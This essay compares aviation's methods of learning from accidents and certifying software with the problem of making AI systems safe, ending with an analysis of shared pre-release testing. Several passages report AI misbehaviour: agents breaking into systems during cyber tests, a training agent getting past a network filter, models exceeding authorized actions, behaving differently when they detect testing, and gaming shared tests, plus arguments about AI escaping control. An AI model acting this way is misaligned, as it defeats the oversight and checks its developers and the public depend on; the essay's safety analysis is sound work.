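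*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines one example, Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, an 18-foot section of this Boeing 737's fuselage tore away at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the aircraft. Boeing had divided the metal skin into ten-inch panels with straps between them, so that a tear would open one panel and stop. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches, and engineers believed inspectors would find any crack long before it grew that large. The engineers did not realize that many tiny cracks along a row of rivets could suddenly join into one long crack.

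The engineers' belief rested on laboratory experiments and decades of experience with aluminium aircraft. Downer calls the result an epistemic accident, one that happens because a well-founded belief turns out to be false. He argues that such accidents are more likely in highly innovative designs, that they teach engineers something new, and that they are likely to recur until engineers correct the belief.

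Downer (2024) argues in *Rational Accidents* that manufacturers made jetliners reliable by learning from failures over several decades. They investigated accidents and near misses at great expense and accepted findings that they were at fault. They also kept their designs similar, often delaying or giving up attractive innovations, so that lessons from old aircraft still applied to new ones. Reliability calculations for a new airliner can be accurate because it closely resembles aircraft with long service records. Downer concludes that aviation's practices transfer to other technologies much less easily than people think.

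This explanation is historical, and nobody can test it by rerunning aviation's history with less stable designs. The A320's flight-control software and the 787's mostly composite structure were also large innovations, yet neither led to the long series of accidents that a strict version of Downer's account might predict. Downer discusses composites and Concorde in a chapter on the limits of the explanation. Terrain-warning equipment also worked within a few years, though airlines added it to familiar aircraft.

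Downer does accept some transfers from aviation. In *Book Review*, which reviews a study of how airlines manage risk, Downer suggests that operating theatres and reactor control rooms could also make better use of near misses. AI developers can adopt a reporting scheme to learn from their own near misses, but they should not expect to match aviation's accident rate if they keep changing the design.

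### Accidents that repeat and accidents that do not

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about complex technology. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that small faults will sometimes combine in ways nobody could foresee. He thought disaster was especially likely in systems with many parts that interact unexpectedly and where trouble spreads too fast for people to intervene. He put large aircraft in this category, along with nuclear power plants.

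Researchers at Berkeley studied organizations that perform reliably in demanding conditions, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, to find what they have in common. Their approach is called high-reliability theory. The airlines' record seems to support it but doesn't refute Perrow, who said that such accidents were inevitable, not that they were common. Airlines also have an advantage over a single reactor, because trouble that spreads quickly through one aircraft rarely reaches another.

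Perrow's theory concerns accidents caused by chance combinations of small faults, and it covers few of aviation's failures in shared designs. He discussed the DC-10's cargo door, but Downer points out that a single faulty latch was enough to cause those accidents. One bad sensor was likewise enough to trigger MCAS, the software behind the 737 MAX crashes. A chance combination is unlikely to happen twice, so repairing the rest of the fleet afterwards prevents little. A flaw in a shared design will keep causing accidents until someone corrects it, and the correction protects every copy. Aviation's methods suit such flaws, provided that people have the chance to investigate and repair them.

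### Enough comparable trials

Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, most of them similar, so investigators can compare a flight that went wrong with many that did not. AI products have even more uses to compare. For frequent, limited harms, such as bad medical advice or the facial recognition errors that the World Economic Forum article mentions, developers could collect better data than airlines ever had. Self-driving cars also fit the aviation model fairly well, since they make many similar trips and a crash harms a limited number of people. A column in Communications of the ACM argues for applying aviation's experience with flight controls to self-driving cars.

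Severe AI failures may depend on conditions that have seldom occurred. For example, a billion safe answers to questions are little evidence of how a model would act with control of a company's computers. Flights are also comparable with one another because the weather does not adapt to an aircraft's defences, whereas people who want to misuse a model keep trying new requests until one works.

Developers can create some of the missing trials. Anthropic found six break-ins by searching more than 141,000 runs of its cyberattack tests, a large enough sample to estimate a rate. But that rate applies only to those tests, and models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

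### Failures that people can survive and investigate

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can learn by trial and error only while their models are too weak to escape their control. If a model is strong enough to defeat humanity and its developers have made a serious mistake, nobody will be left to learn from it. The book compares the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot bring back for repairs.

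Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted part of this argument in a 2022 essay, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed that people have to get the first critical attempt right, but thought they could learn something useful from experiments and failures before it. On this view, weaker models will fail in smaller ways first, and developers can use those failures to prepare.

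The disagreement is about how well a weak model's failures predict a strong one's. If both fail for the same reasons, developers can find a remedy and test it on the weak model in advance. But a weak model may behave well only because misbehaving would not succeed. Its good record would then be misleading, and a remedy that seemed to work on it might fail on its successor.

The break-ins during Irregular's tests in 2026 are some evidence for Christiano's view. Models harmed real organizations on a small scale, and people could investigate and fix the test environment. The break-ins also show that warnings can go unnoticed, since the first one went undiscovered for about three months. Aviation also had early warnings that did not prevent disasters, as with the DC-10's cargo door and the MD-11's engine mount.

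An AI failure is easier to document than a plane crash, because developers can keep a full record of what the model wrote and did. But it is harder to explain, because they often cannot trace an action to a cause inside the model, whereas investigators of the 737's rudder could put a valve on a bench and make it jam. Harvard Magazine's *When Systems Fracture* raises the question of whether people can make a new technology safe without the cycle of catastrophes that steamship lines and explosives makers went through. Smaller AI failures could make this possible, but only if developers investigate them as thoroughly as they would a catastrophe.

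### Designs that stay the same

Boeing has built versions of the 737 since the 1960s. AI developers often replace their leading models within months and may change a model while people are using it.

Suppose a model has a flaw serious enough to notice that appears on average once in two years of use. If the developer replaces the model after six months, there is only about a 22 per cent chance that the flaw will have appeared. People will probably discover it eventually if later models have it too, but if each model has a new flaw, most flaws will not appear before their model is replaced, and developers will learn little about the kinds of mistakes they are making.

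Some lessons carry over from one model to the next because most large language models use the same basic architecture and developers reuse data and training methods. But developers release a new model largely because it can do things the old one could not, and the old model's record is least informative about those new abilities.

Breaking Defense notes that companies can repair or upgrade software much faster than they can fix a flawed physical prototype. This speed is an advantage when the fault is in a test environment or a filter. But if the repair requires retraining the model, the result is a somewhat different design with no service record.

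*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes how the aviation standard DO-330 handles changes to the software tools that engineers use in certification. If a tool itself changes, the applicant must requalify whatever the change affects. If only its environment changes, the applicant must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. AI developers could treat safety tests the same way, so that a result for one version did not count for the next until someone had shown that it still applied.

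### Requirements that engineers can check

Aviation regulators assess software under the DO-178C standard, which is strictest for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe. Engineers must be able to trace each system requirement through more detailed software requirements to specific lines of code, and to the tests that check them. They must also be able to trace every line of code back to a requirement.

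Suppose a requirement limits how far the software may move a control surface. An engineer can point to the code that applies the limit and to a test that tries to exceed it. Code that serves no requirement is a defect even if it works, because it might do something nobody intended.

A learned system's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers rather than on lines of code written to produce it. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers until the system performs well on examples. Engineers generally cannot tell which numbers fulfil a given requirement or which produce a behaviour nobody asked for.

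EASA, the European regulator, studied this problem with the company Daedalean in two reports called *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. Zietsman quotes the second as concluding that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". Zietsman adds that language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Developers can remove most of this randomness. The greater difficulty is that they cannot read the model, as they can read ordinary code, to see how it would handle a case they had not tested.

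European authorities are developing a substitute. In its guidance, EASA asks for "learning assurance", evidence about the training data, the training process and the finished system's performance. According to Zietsman, under ED-324, a standard due in December 2026, developers would define the system's operating conditions, track its data and versions, and set statistical limits on its errors. This could work for a system that recognizes runways, because engineers can list the relevant kinds of weather, light and runway and collect pictures of each. Nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose model that people use for medicine, programming and thousands of other tasks.

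EASA is also moving in stages. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) describes its first guidance, from 2021, for the least autonomous uses of machine learning, and a 2023 proposal that added the next level. EASA originally planned to issue guidance for fully autonomous systems in 2028. Aviation has so far dealt with AI mainly by delaying its use in critical functions, as Hunt also found. Barr and Imroz present aviation's strict rules as a good model for dealing with AI's weaknesses, but AI developers who copied aviation's delay would have to hold back models they could not yet check, which is a much greater sacrifice than sharing incident reports.

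Zietsman suggests applying aviation's requirements to the written instructions and policies that govern an AI system instead of to the system itself. A document can state what counts as success, how someone will verify it, and when the instructions must be reviewed. This is useful, but a model may not follow even complete instructions. Zietsman also reports that 37 per cent of such documents fall below an acceptable standard. That figure comes from the same research programme as the scoring framework Zietsman promotes.

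Even where DO-178C works, it can miss shared flaws because it mainly checks that software meets its requirements. Those requirements can be wrong, as they were for the collision-avoidance units at Überlingen. Even if AI developers could trace every behaviour to a requirement, they would still need people to question the requirements.

### The power to stop every copy

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can withdraw it everywhere at once, which is faster than any regulator can ground an aircraft type. The developer loses this power if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone can then copy the model and run it privately.

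*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. Fifteen relied on underlying technology that was already in commercial use. But the evidence came from four large providers, so the ratings do not cover models that people run on their own hardware. Ansari judged none of the methods adequate against a highly capable state running its own AI systems, and found that people can remove a model's built-in restrictions by retraining it.

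Developers stopped some of their own work in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, as it described in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

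On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, according to the Press Trust of India, said it would pause other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

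These pauses show that companies will sometimes stop expensive work despite competition. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model before release is the most encouraging case, because the company was responding to test results rather than to public harm. But each company chose what to pause and when to resume. China and the European Union grounded the 737 MAX while the FAA still considered it safe to fly, but none of the 2026 pauses tested whether an outside authority could overrule an AI developer in the same way.

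A shared fault can also make it harder to withdraw AI models. Customers can switch to another company's model if only one is faulty, but if all the leading models have the same fault, withdrawing them could disrupt hospitals, banks and other users at the same time. Officials would therefore be under more pressure to wait for proof than they were with the A320, where the software repair was quick.

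### A common test before release

Suppose five developers agree to test every new model for the ability to break into computer networks without human help. They use one set of test tasks, run by one outside tester, and one body decides whether each model is safe to release. Developers with few security experts get a better test than they could write themselves. Researchers can compare the results, and when somebody finds a gap in the test, they can close it for all five.

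The disadvantage is that the same error can let a dangerous model through at every company. In an example with invented figures, all five models have the dangerous ability. The common tasks may fail to cover it (a 4 per cent chance), the tester may fail to get the models to show it (4 per cent), or the approving body may misjudge the results (2 per cent). Tasks that one developer writes alone fail to cover the ability more often, 10 per cent of the time. The example assumes that the errors are independent and that a model is held back if any test reveals the danger.

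| What the developers use | Average number of dangerous models released | At least one released | All five released |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task set, one tester, one approving body | 0.48 | 10% | 10% |
| Five private task sets instead of the common one | 0.77 | 44% | 6% |
| The common task set plus five private ones | 0.31 | 7% | 6% |
| The same, plus a second tester for every model | 0.13 | 4% | 2% |

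Replacing the common tasks with private ones makes it less likely that all five models pass, but much more likely that at least one does. If a single release could cause a catastrophe, that would be worse overall. Adding private tasks to the common ones lowers both risks, because a dangerous model then has to pass two sets of tasks. A second tester helps for the same reason. However, extra tests cost money and will sometimes hold back a safe model.

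Nearly all of the remaining 2 per cent comes from the approving body. A second body would help only if it saw the original results and reached its own judgement, which foreign regulators could not do when they first reviewed the 737 MAX.

Real errors would overlap more than these figures assume, because people who write tests read the same research and tend to find the same problems hard. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that aviation regulators' assumptions about redundancy also lead to imperfect predictions. If there is a 3 per cent chance that no test writer has thought of the relevant kind of attack, the chance that all five models pass cannot fall below 3 per cent, however many task sets and testers the developers add. Once the chance nears that floor, they would gain more from looking for new kinds of attack, or from limiting what a released model can reach, than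 from another version of the same test.

The common test may also become less accurate with use. Developers want to pass it, so they may train their models on similar tasks, and the test's own tasks may leak into training data. Scores would then rise at every company even if the models were no safer. Private tasks could reveal this, because a model would do much better on the common test than on the private tasks. Outside testers would have to write the private tasks and keep them secret from developers.

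The five developers should still share one rule about warnings. If a private test finds the dangerous ability in one model, its developer should tell the other four, and they should test their own models again before release. Without this rule, each private test protects against only one company's model.
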